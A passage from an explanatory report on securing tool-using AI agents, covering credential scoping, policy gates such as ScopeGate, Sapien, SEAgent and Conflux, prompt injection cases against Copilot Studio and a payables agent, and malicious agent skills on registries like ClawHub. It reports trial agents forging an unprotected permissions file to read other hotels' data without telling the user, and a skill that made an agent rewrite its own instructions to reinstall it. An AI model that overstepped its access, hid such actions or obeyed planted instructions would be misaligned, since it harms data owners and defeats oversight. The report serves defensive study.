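Their remedy is to take the choice away from the model. In their example, a tool for looking up hotel reservations accepts a status, a date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. The server takes the permitted hotels from a signed token, and a layer below the tool uses them to filter every query. The strongest version uses row-level security, in which the database restricts which rows an account can see. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this built in, but the researchers' MySQL database does not, so they designed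 a substitute from database views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The agent's account could read the views but not the underlying tables, so a query that bypassed the views would fail.

Every table in a query needs its own filter. In the hotel database, one kind of link between tables led to a record owned by a different hotel in 15.72% of rows, often because a returning guest had first registered elsewhere. A query that filtered only the reservations would have returned those guests' names and phone numbers.

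Removing the identifier does not by itself reduce the 200,000 rows to 5,000. If Maria's token covers 40 subsidiaries, a tool that takes its scope from the token can return rows from all 40. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits an agent to what its credential covers, not to the tenant intended for the session. To reach 5,000 rows, Maria would have to select the subsidiary in the program's own interface, and the software would then exchange her token for one that covers only that subsidiary. Letting the model select the subsidiary would bring back the original problem.

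### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested the idea with agents doing hotel work. Each agent acted for a user with access to three hotels but was working in only one. The researchers counted a leak whenever the server's log showed that a tool had returned another hotel's row. They compared three designs: a tool with a checked hotel identifier, a tool without one, and the checked tool with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The 373 trials covered eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several GPT models.

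In some trials the user gave an ordinary-sounding reason to fetch another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. With the checked identifier, the agent tried to fetch them in 26 of 41 trials. The server supplied them every time because it is designed to accept any hotel whose data the user is allowed to see. It's debatable whether these were attacks, since the user was entitled to the figures and had asked for them, but the trials show that the check cannot keep an agent within one hotel.

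The models' behavior varied much more. The three GPT-5.6 models made none of the 15 requests they were asked to make. Claude made the request in all 18 trials without the standing instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The researchers also tried openly hostile text, either presented as a system order or hidden in a guest's note. With the checked identifier, there were leaks in 46 of 132 such trials. Gemini leaked in 27 of its 36 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36, while Claude and the GPT-5.6 models never leaked. The same text produced no leaks in 108 trials of the other two designs. This is little evidence about the designs, because those trials used only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had also resisted the text with the checked identifier.

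With the identifier removed, the server never accepted a call for another hotel in 56 trials with the ordinary-sounding request. Even so, 12 agents obtained another hotel's rows, 11 of them running Gemini and one GPT-5.4 mini. They had general access to the machine and forged the list of permitted hotels, which the test setup kept in an unprotected file. None of them told the user, and the researchers' first detector caught only 5 of the 12.

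A signed token should prevent this, because an agent can't change one without invalidating the signature. The researchers sent their live server requests with missing, altered and unsigned tokens, and it refused them all, but they did not test whether it accepted a valid one. Signing does not protect against theft. Some agents in the experiment used another trial's file, and the log attributed their reads to that trial. The same could happen with a copied token, which would pass the signature check, so the agent should not be able to read stored tokens either.

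The four researchers studied only the hotel system, and three of them work for the company that runs it. The failure rates may not carry over to other companies, but the flaw in checking a model-supplied identifier does not depend on those rates.

### The cost in query speed

Filtering every query by a list of tenants can make a database much slower. Databases find rows quickly through an index, but the obvious ways of comparing each row with a list held in the session prevent the database from using the index properly. On the largest indexed table, with three permitted hotels, one such filter took a median of 5.8 seconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it to look up each permitted hotel in turn, which took 0.1 seconds, about 57 times faster. The rewrite helps only if the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables in use had none.

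The company's live system used a weaker design, in which the application adds the filter, because the researchers lacked approval to change the main database. Any code that bypassed the application's filter could read every hotel's data. This design was also slower. Queries took about 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels but 10 seconds for a user with 15, because the database switched to a worse search method. The database-enforced version took 1.5 seconds for a user with 20 hotels. The researchers attribute the jump to a missing index but could not add one to check.

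The system also opened a new database connection for each request so that one user's permissions could not carry over to the next. This added 0.64 seconds to each request, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although part of the delay came from the researchers' network route. Reusing connections would be faster, but a mistake in resetting the permissions would expose another hotel's data without an error message.

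### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a narrow token can't show that the user wanted the action it permits. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a document. Hidden text in the document makes the agent change a customer's e-mail address and trigger a password reset. The user asked for neither action, but every credential the agent used was valid, narrow and short-lived.

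Researchers at Capsule Security carried out a similar attack on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). They entered instructions in an ordinary form field. An agent that processed the form treated them as its own instructions, collected customer records from the lists it was connected to and e-mailed them out. Microsoft's safety system flagged the behavior, but the data was still sent. The researchers made Salesforce's Agentforce leak customer records in much the same way. Salesforce called that leak a matter of configuration and pointed to its optional human approval step.

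The Copilot Studio flaw is listed as CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and states that an attacker needs no login. The US cybersecurity agency listed no known exploitation in an assessment dated two days after the record appeared in January. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

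A narrower credential could have reduced the harm. An agent that only files form entries doesn't need to read the whole customer list or send e-mail to outsiders, and the theft would have failed if the agent had lacked either permission. But an agent that answers customers' questions by e-mail would need a credential with both.

The payables agent has the same problem. If Maria asks it to record changes in supplier details, it needs a token that allows edits, and it can use that token to save the thief's account number. Limiting the token to one subsidiary and one minute protects the suppliers of the other 39 subsidiaries, and investigators can identify both Maria and the agent from the log. Preventing the edit requires checking the account number outside the model.

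## Checking each action outside the model

Per-call authorization decides whether each tool call may run with the specific values it contains. A policy gate, software that sits between the model and its tools, makes this decision outside the model. A manipulated model can still request any tool call, but the call runs only if the gate allows it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool call as the point where two kinds of record meet, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information behind the request came from. Policy gates differ mainly in how much they use the second kind, and the simplest don't use it.

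### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Companies already decide which tools to connect to an agent. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating and argues that common software for building agents treats it as if it were authorization. If the payables agent has a supplier-update tool, capability gating allows every update. The software usually also checks the form of a call, for example that the account number is text, but the thief's account number passes that check.

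In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three checks whether the values a model supplies for a tool call are allowed. LangChain finds the tool the model named and runs it with the model's values. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the tool doesn't exist, it returns an error to the model without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit limits which operations an agent can perform, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

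Developers can add such a check themselves, and LangChain offers optional human approval. The audit covered only the default behavior of specific versions of public code, and Stripe's hosted server may have checks that outsiders can't see.

The missing check matters because some models often request unauthorized actions when manipulated. Mellafe Zuvic also tested 27 models with planted text that presented a forbidden action as a step in the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the call, although the test setup prevented any real effect. The mean success rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

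In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of trials when the planted text was only a command, and in all of them when the text presented the action as part of the task. The payables e-mail uses the second approach, because recording a supplier's new bank account looks like part of paying the invoice. One person wrote all of these attacks, each lasted a single turn, and the averages for the two groups of models have no confidence intervals. Developers have also released newer models since. Still, a company that processes thousands of invoices has a reason to choose a cheap model.

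### ScopeGate on the payables e-mail

Mellafe Zuvic built a gate called ScopeGate to supply the missing check. It contains no language model, only ordinary code that compares each call with a policy written by the company. Suppose the payables policy covers two tools, one for updating a supplier's account and one for scheduling payments. The e-mail leads the agent to request an update with the thief's account number and then a payment of 12,400 euros. ScopeGate puts each request through these stages and stops at the first failure:

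1. **Scope.** The gate refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, even if someone has connected it to the agent. Both payables tools are on the list.
2. **Allowed values.** Some arguments may take only values on an approved list. Here the account number must belong to the accounts that the company has verified. The thief's account doesn't, so the gate refuses the update.
3. **Money ceiling.** For tools that move money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit. The agent's limit is 10,000 euros, so the gate would refuse the payment even if it went to the right supplier.
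4. **Idempotency.** An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For tools that need this property, the gate requires a key that identifies the operation, supplied by the surrounding software and not by the model. A payment system can use the key to recognize a repeated request and pay only once. The gate itself checks only that the key is there.
5. **Default deny.** The gate allows a call only if it passes every check, and it refuses the call if anything goes wrong during checking.

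*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a stricter protection against repeated actions. The software records a call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. It also takes the facts it needs directly from the company's systems, so a planted note claiming that a customer approved the action has no effect.

ScopeGate's protection depends on an accurate list of verified accounts. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from the model, even indirectly. Taking the list from the supplier table would break this rule, because the payables agent can edit that table. If the thief's account got into the table, the gate would accept every later payment to it. A separate list maintained by employees avoids this problem, but the gate then refuses an honest supplier's new account until an employee verifies it.

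Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls, each a disguised or malformed unauthorized request, and none passed. In another test, a model acting as the attacker was given the reason for each refusal and could try again, for 40 rounds. The gate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized attempts, and in most of the other rounds its output was malformed. In a replica of a payment assistant, a message about changed payment details led two cheap models to attempt an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and the gate blocked every attempt. It also allowed all 10 harmless calls in a control test. These are small tests by the gate's own developer, with simulated payments.

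The prepared calls showed that an earlier version of ScopeGate failed open, meaning it allowed calls it couldn't evaluate. Its money ceiling refused amounts above the limit but allowed amounts that weren't valid numbers. The current version accepts only valid numbers within the permitted range.

### How much the strictness of the check matters

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured the difference between listing tools and checking calls. They gave 13 office and industrial tasks to two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and placed progressively stricter gates between the models and their tools. They ran 156 attacks against each combination of model and gate, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's goal was carried out. They also wrote 33 versions of unauthorized calls and counted how many each gate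 would let through.

| Gate | Unauthorized versions admitted | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on values | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on values | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 of 33 | 1% | 8% |

The gates didn't make the models harder to fool. Behind the strictest gate, the larger model still requested the attacker's action in 84% of attacks. The stricter value checks did no better than the simple ones in the model tests because the planted attacks didn't vary the way values were written. An attacker who varied it would gain much more from the weaker gate.

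All the attacks that got past the strictest gate targeted the same task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. The agent had permission to write the report, so no check on the tool or the file could stop the attack. Similarly, the payables agent could add a false note that a colleague had verified a supplier's account.

The gates interfered little with ordinary work in this test. The larger model completed 99% of its normal tasks with or without the strictest gate. The smaller model completed 50% without the gate and 71% with it, because the gate blocked some of the model's mistakes.

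Missing rules are a bigger problem. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model fully under the attacker's control and rated the resulting harm from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with a complete set of rules, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%. The severity ratings are the researchers' own assumptions, so the rise matters more than the exact figures.

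### Writing rules for each task

Limiting permissions to the task works best, but a general-purpose assistant may get a new kind of task every few minutes. Several systems therefore have a language model write the rules from the user's request. In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), the model can tighten its rules as the task proceeds but needs approval to loosen them. With Progent, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without it, even though the test approved every loosening automatically. CaMeL, the planning defense from the smart-home test, also tracks where each value came from and checks it against policies at every call. Aljumaily and colleagues report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

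Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, go further by letting the rules depend on what has already happened. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require it to look up the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. The model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so planted text can't reach it.

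To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, while a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83–87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 62–85% of those attacks, and the tool list ruled out 22–35%.

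On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of content, which a fixed rule can't judge. Sapien can ask a language model, for example, whether an e-mail faithfully summarizes a document, but the researchers assumed an attacker could fool that model too.

Sapien also blocked some legitimate work. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury." On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a gate. In a sample of 80 runs on Toolathlon, they completed 43 with Sapien and 45 without. Writing the policy also takes time, and the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548. The approach works best with narrow tools, because it is easy to check a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount, but not a tool that runs any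 program the model writes.

Rules tied to earlier results don't solve the payables problem. If Maria asks the agent to record changed bank details from the inbox, a policy could require the new account number to match one in a supplier's e-mail. The thief's number would pass because it appears in an e-mail. A gate can catch this only if it checks the source of the number.

### Following information between tools and agents

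SEAgent, the gate that Ji and colleagues built, tracks information as it moves through the system. Developers or operators first label every tool. The labels record whether the tool deals with something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Agents also get a trust label, and document stores get labels for trust and privacy.

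While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph with a node for each user, agent, tool call and document store, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Each rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted external source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. In the payables case, the path runs from the e-mail tool to the agent to the supplier-update tool, so SEAgent blocks the edit. It would also block the edit if one agent read the inbox and passed the job to another.

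SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each request, so that a web search in the morning doesn't make an unrelated request in the afternoon look suspicious. It keeps earlier requests and tool results in a separate memory, each with its origin. If a later request needs one of them, SEAgent restores it to the context and adds its path back to the graph. This lets SEAgent trace an instruction to its source even if it was planted during an earlier request.

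No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39% succeeded on AgentDojo without a defense. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules to cover these kinds of attack, so the results show that the mechanism works when the rules fit. Unlike ScopeGate, SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so an attack that nobody anticipated would get through.

The researchers used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how SEAgent affects ordinary work. It raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and had a false-alarm rate of 5.1% on longer ones. Those false alarms came from only two tasks, in which an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it.

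SEAgent completed 75% of tasks that needed one tool, compared with 70% for the unprotected agent, but 71% of tasks that needed two, compared with 79%. With its memory switched on, it averaged 68% across all tasks, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. In that setup, a one-tool task used about 35% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The checks took only a few milliseconds. The memory saved tokens in longer multi-agent conversations, but the researchers ran that test without labels or rules.

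API-Bank probably understates how many false alarms an agent like the payables one would cause. The agent's job is to read messages from outsiders and change company records, which is the path that SEAgent's rule forbids. The labels don't distinguish a supplier's e-mail from a thief's, or an outsider's message from a colleague's if both arrive through the same tool.

### Requiring permission from everyone involved

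Buckley and Schroeder de Witt designed Conflux to stop privilege escalation as they define it. For each action, Conflux's gate lists the principals whose information reached the model or supplied an important argument. It allows the action only if the company's existing access rules let all of them perform it. The company doesn't have to label tools or write a new policy language.

When Maria asks the payables agent to process the inbox, the list for the account change contains Maria and the sender of the e-mail. The sender can't edit the supplier table, so Conflux blocks the change.

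Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an agent never escalates privileges in this sense if five conditions hold:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the gate and runs only if the gate's checks allow it.
2. The records name everyone who influenced the action. This includes anyone who steered the choice of tool or controlled which messages reached the model.
3. The gate applies the rule correctly.
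4. The action that runs is exactly the one the gate checked, and nobody's permissions have changed in between.
5. The list of principals isn't empty and contains no source of unknown origin.

Let $DC(e,a)$ be the list that the gate compiled, with $I_{sem}$ and $P_t$ standing for real influence and current permission as before. The proof shows that

$$I_{sem}(e,a) \subseteq DC(e,a) \subseteq \{u : P_t(u,a)\}$$

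Accurate records guarantee that the list includes everyone who influenced the action. The gate blocks an action if anyone on its list lacks permission, so everyone listed for an action that passes has permission. The fourth condition ensures that this still holds for the action that actually runs. The fifth prevents an action from passing because its list is empty. Everyone who influenced the action therefore had permission, so it wasn't an escalation.

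Under this rule, reading more can only reduce what an agent may do, because each new author on the list is another person who needs permission. The payables agent can keep new e-mails from blocking this week's payments by scheduling them from the accounts on file before it opens the inbox, which adds every sender to the list. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of tasks to account for this, or reading untrusted documents in a separate run, but they haven't tested such a planner with a working agent.

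### Why the gate needs facts the model can't see

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also give a reason for placing the check outside the model. Suppose the company's treasury staff may edit supplier accounts, and the agent reads a memo asking it to replace an account number. Either a treasury employee or a thief could have written the same memo, word for word. A fixed rule that uses only the text in front of the model and the user's request has to make the same decision in both cases, so it either allows the thief's unauthorized edit or blocks the employee's authorized one.

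A more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes the two cases. Adding the author's name to the memo doesn't solve it either, since the thief can type the same name. The system has to record the author separately, in a place the thief can't change.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt show that a rule limited to what the model sees can't block every unauthorized action without also blocking authorized ones. They state the result more strongly, as a proof that no such rule can guarantee that an unauthorized action never gets through. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a rule that refuses everything would guarantee it, though they note that such a rule completes no tasks.

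They also prove a converse result. Suppose two invoices are due and Maria may pay either, but she has asked the agent to pay only one. The permissions and the list of principals are the same for both payments, so a gate with only that information can't determine which one she wants. Something has to interpret her request, and in practice the model does. The two results support having the gate limit the possible actions and the model choose among them.

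### What still gets through, and what gets blocked

Keeping accurate records is the hardest of the five conditions to meet. Even the mail gateway that holds back a warning has to be recorded as an author, and most companies have no reason to do that. The records also determine how much legitimate work the gate blocks. In a test on 208 simulated tasks that the agent could complete securely, Conflux's rule refused 35 when the records listed everyone who might have written a source, and none when they listed only confirmed authors. In both versions the rule stopped all 48 insecure actions, whereas checking only the person who made the request stopped none. The test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would give up after a refusal.

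Conflux, SEAgent and ScopeGate would all refuse the honest supplier's new account number as well as the thief's. ScopeGate would accept the supplier's number once an employee had verified the account and added it to the list. Under Conflux, an employee with permission to edit the table could confirm the number independently and enter it, so the change wouldn't depend on the e-mail.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a more flexible approach that requires separate authority for each value in a tool call and for the call itself. In the paper's main example, an agent may take the name of the failed file from an outside log, but the log's contents can't be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. A version for paying invoices could accept the invoice number from an e-mail but not the bank account. In 400 tests with a coding agent, no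 unauthorized action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 include garbled output as well as refusals, so we can't tell from this result how many tasks failed because of the gate.

None of these gates stops attackers from using authority they already have. Conflux would allow the payment prompted by the dishonest clerk's hidden instruction. ScopeGate would limit the payment to verified accounts, but the clerk could still direct money to the wrong verified supplier.

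Checking calls one at a time also misses their combined effect. ScopeGate's ceiling would block a payment of 12,400 euros but allow two payments of 6,200. A review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues names limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems. Conflux's theorem doesn't cover sending messages, so it wouldn't rule out the theft of customer records by e-mail that Capsule Security demonstrated on Copilot Studio.

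There is little evidence on how these gates handle actions with real effects. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they don't show whether Conflux would stop a harmful change or how many useful changes it would block. ScopeGate's payments were simulated, and the other gates faced benchmark tasks. None of these studies tested a gate on a company's real payments.

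## How malware reaches agents and users disguised as tools

A policy gate controls only the calls that pass through it. If the payables agent asks to install a skill, the gate can block the installation. But once the skill is installed, its code may be able to read files and send data out without making a tool call, so an attacker may need approval only for the installation.

### Victim, installer and distributor

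An agent can play three roles in such an attack. It is a victim when it installs a tool that attacks the agent itself, for example by stealing its credentials or planting false notes in its memory. It is an installer when it runs malware that targets the passwords and files on its user's computer. It is a distributor when it gets another agent, or a person who trusts its advice, to install malware.

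Suppose the payables agent installs the skill that the thief's e-mail recommends for opening the protected document. If the skill plants a note that a colleague has verified the thief's account, the agent is a victim. If the skill tells the agent to run a helper program that copies the passwords saved on the office computer, the agent is an installer. If the agent tells Maria that she needs the program too, and she installs it on her laptop, the agent is a distributor. The same skill can do all three, but the damage occurs in different places. Confining the agent to its own machine limits what the skill can reach in the first two cases but does not protect Maria's laptop.

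An agent can install the wrong software even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. Many websites now publish text files that explain their products to AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 8,265 of these files on the sites of defense contractors, technology companies and other large firms. Files on 120 sites referred to unregistered software packages or web domains because of typing errors, abandoned projects or text a model had made up. The researchers registered some of the names and published test packages that reported back when installed. The first report from inside a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. A criminal could have registered the names first and put malware in the packages.

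VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that turn agents into distributors by making them spread the skills further. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, calls these skills semantic worms. Unlike an ordinary computer worm, which copies itself through a flaw in software, a semantic worm relies on agents following written instructions.

### What a malicious tool can do

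According to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeds only if a user installs the tool, the model selects it for a task, and its code does something harmful. A malicious tool doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to run, as traditional malware often does, because the agent runs it as part of its normal work.

A tool usually can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them along as argument values. However, it inherits the agent's access to the computer's files, which often include the agent's memory, its reference documents and its credentials. Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviors and group them by the three properties that computer security traditionally protects:

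| Property | Harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (keeping data secret) | Sending the user's request and the agent's steps to the attacker; saving them on the computer for later theft; sending out files that hold memory, documents or credentials; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials on outside services |
| Integrity (keeping data and code correct) | Adding false records to the agent's memory or documents; deleting its files; deleting entries in its databases; downloading the attacker's programs |
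| Availability (keeping the system working) | Using up the processor; using up the graphics processor; responding slowly on purpose; encrypting files |

The list mainly covers the agent's own data and omits business records such as the supplier table, which a tool could still reach with a stolen credential. The false records in the second row are the more direct danger for the payables agent, because they could influence payments long after someone removed the tool.

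Malicious tools are also cheap to make. Hu and colleagues had commercial coding models write them and used an automatic check to confirm that each one worked. Despite their safety training, the models produced working tools at an average cost that ranged from 1.3 cents each with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

### The fake prerequisite

Most of the malicious skills that researchers have collected use a simpler method, which needs little or no harmful code in the skill:

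1. The attacker publishes a skill that promises something useful, such as share prices or video summaries, with professional-looking documentation.
2. The documentation says that the skill needs another program first and explains how to get it from somewhere outside the registry.
3. The user or the agent follows the instructions and runs the program.
4. The program is malware, often an infostealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency keys and sends them to the attacker.

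VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined one such skill, which claimed to provide financial data. The package contained almost no code for an antivirus program to recognize, and the harm came from following its instructions. Genuine software often has prerequisites too, so people and models have little reason to suspect an unfamiliar setup step.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compare this method to phishing in *MalSkillBench*. A phishing e-mail might tell an employee to install an urgent security update, while the skill tells an agent to install a required component. In some accounts the person runs the program and in others the agent does, probably depending on the agent's permissions. An agent that can run commands can complete the setup itself, while one that can't may pass the instructions on to its user.

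Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and 86.3% of them used a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so the 86.3% figure mostly reflects one method copied many times. It may also overstate how dominant the method is, since researchers who have seen one copy can easily find the rest. Almost none of the skills relied on prompt injection. A few attacked how the agent is controlled, for example by changing its identity or which instructions take priority.

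### The ClawHub campaign

The fake prerequisite spread on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, in early 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* dates the first 28 malicious skills to January 27–29 and a second wave of 386 to January 31–February 2.

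The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills it found on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, betting bots, video tools, automatic updaters and connections to Google's office programs. Some used misspellings of "ClawHub" as their names. VirusTotal found 314 skills from a single publisher, all of them malicious.

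By February 16, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and the number of malicious ones to 824, including fake security scanners. Guo and colleagues cite a count of 1,184 malicious skills from a separate *ClawHavoc* by Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company. Neither count measures how many people or agents ran the malware.

ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and by screening uploads automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills available in an analysis from February to May. Two of them, published on May 17, posed as assistants for stock traders and delivered new malware through the same kind of fake prerequisite as the January wave. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

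Two of the five skills contained no malware. One claimed to give advice on banks and brokers, but it made the agent recommend products through links that paid the skill's developer, who could change the list of products at any time without updating the skill. The other induced agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token before the agents received any, and sell it after outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. A search for malicious programs would miss both schemes, because the harm is in the advice or the transaction itself.

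### Clean skills that turned hostile

In a later campaign, the attacker published harmless skills first and changed them once people had begun to install them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign from July 2, 2026, when the attacker set up a look-alike of the organization behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's source code, including its skills. By July 5 the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were gathering installs on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel.

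On July 11 the attacker changed the skills' setup guide to instruct agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for credentials, including keys to cloud services, code repositories and databases. That day six of the skills had a combined 46,600 installs, and the leading one was eighth on the registry's trending list. By August 2 the whole family had passed 1.7 million installs.

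The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller than the 1.7 million installs the registry counted. One person can account for many installs, and the total combines several skills that often referred users to one another. The hostile instructions were also in a guide that agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who already had the program running might never have triggered them. But a single run could expose a company's most valuable credentials, so even a small fraction of 1.7 million would be serious.

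The same attacker also published two hostile packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Defenders identified the first, published on July 13, in less than two hours, and the second, published a week later, in less than one. The skills remained available for three weeks after they turned hostile. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Security companies have monitored PyPI for years, but skill registries are new, and the harmful part of a skill may be an ordinary-looking sentence.

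Any skill can change in this way. A company that reviewed the Paperclip skills on July 10 would have approved them. The antivirus company ESET warns that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for a day and then change it back before anyone noticed.

Install counts are therefore a poor sign of safety. In August 2026, Zenity (2026) reported another malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs. It had gone undetected for months and become one of the 150 most popular skills in its registry. Of the few dozen skills that Zenity judged dangerous, more than 30% made Claude Code or OpenClaw download and run malware. One directed the agent to change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Zenity announced these results together with a new scanning service.

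Attackers can also take over a genuine tool. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes three malicious versions of a real plugin that gives OpenClaw long-term memory. Users could be infected just by updating the plugin. The malicious versions came from an account that had previously published legitimate ones, which suggests that the attacker had taken over the account. The malware ran when the agent's software started and each time the agent retrieved a memory for a user's prompt. It also exposed the prompts to the attacker.

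### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from 0.16% to about 17%. The highest, which Unit 42 cites, comes from the security company Bitdefender and covers the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the first few weeks after the platform's release. The table compares four others:

| Source | Registry and date | What counted | Malicious skills | Share |
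|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two indexes of public code, January 2026 | Harmful behavior in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| *Technical Report* | Several marketplaces, 2026 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Skills judged malicious in an audit | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi's update | ClawHub, February 16, 2026 | Skills judged malicious in continued scans | 824 of more than 10,700 | Under 8% |

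Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figure in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The security company Snyk reports the second in *Technical Report* (2026), and also found critical security issues in 13.4% of the skills it scanned.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of registry. Liu and colleagues used two sites that automatically index skills from public code repositories, so most of their sample probably consists of ordinary developers' files. ClawHub accepted uploads from almost anyone, and attackers targeted it directly.

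The date of a sample matters almost as much. Liu and colleagues collected theirs in January, and the larger ClawHub wave began on the last day of that month. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because the registry nearly quadrupled. A share measured during an attack on a small registry therefore can't be applied to the same registry a few months later.

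Even within a single sample, the number of malicious skills can depend on how "malicious" is defined. Liu and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds at a time, with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined each of those and confirmed 157 as malicious, which required evidence of intentional abuse and not just a mistake. The registries later removed all 157.

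This procedure rarely labels an honest developer's skill malicious, but it misses some attacks. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand, they classified 1.9% as attacks that the test had missed. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the true number of malicious skills would be about 235, or 0.24% of the sample. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't created. Counting all of those as malicious would raise the share to about 4%, but the paper doesn't show that this dormant code was hostile. Automated scanners don't settle the question either. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, reports that three scanners agreed in flagging only 0.69% of 67,453 skills.

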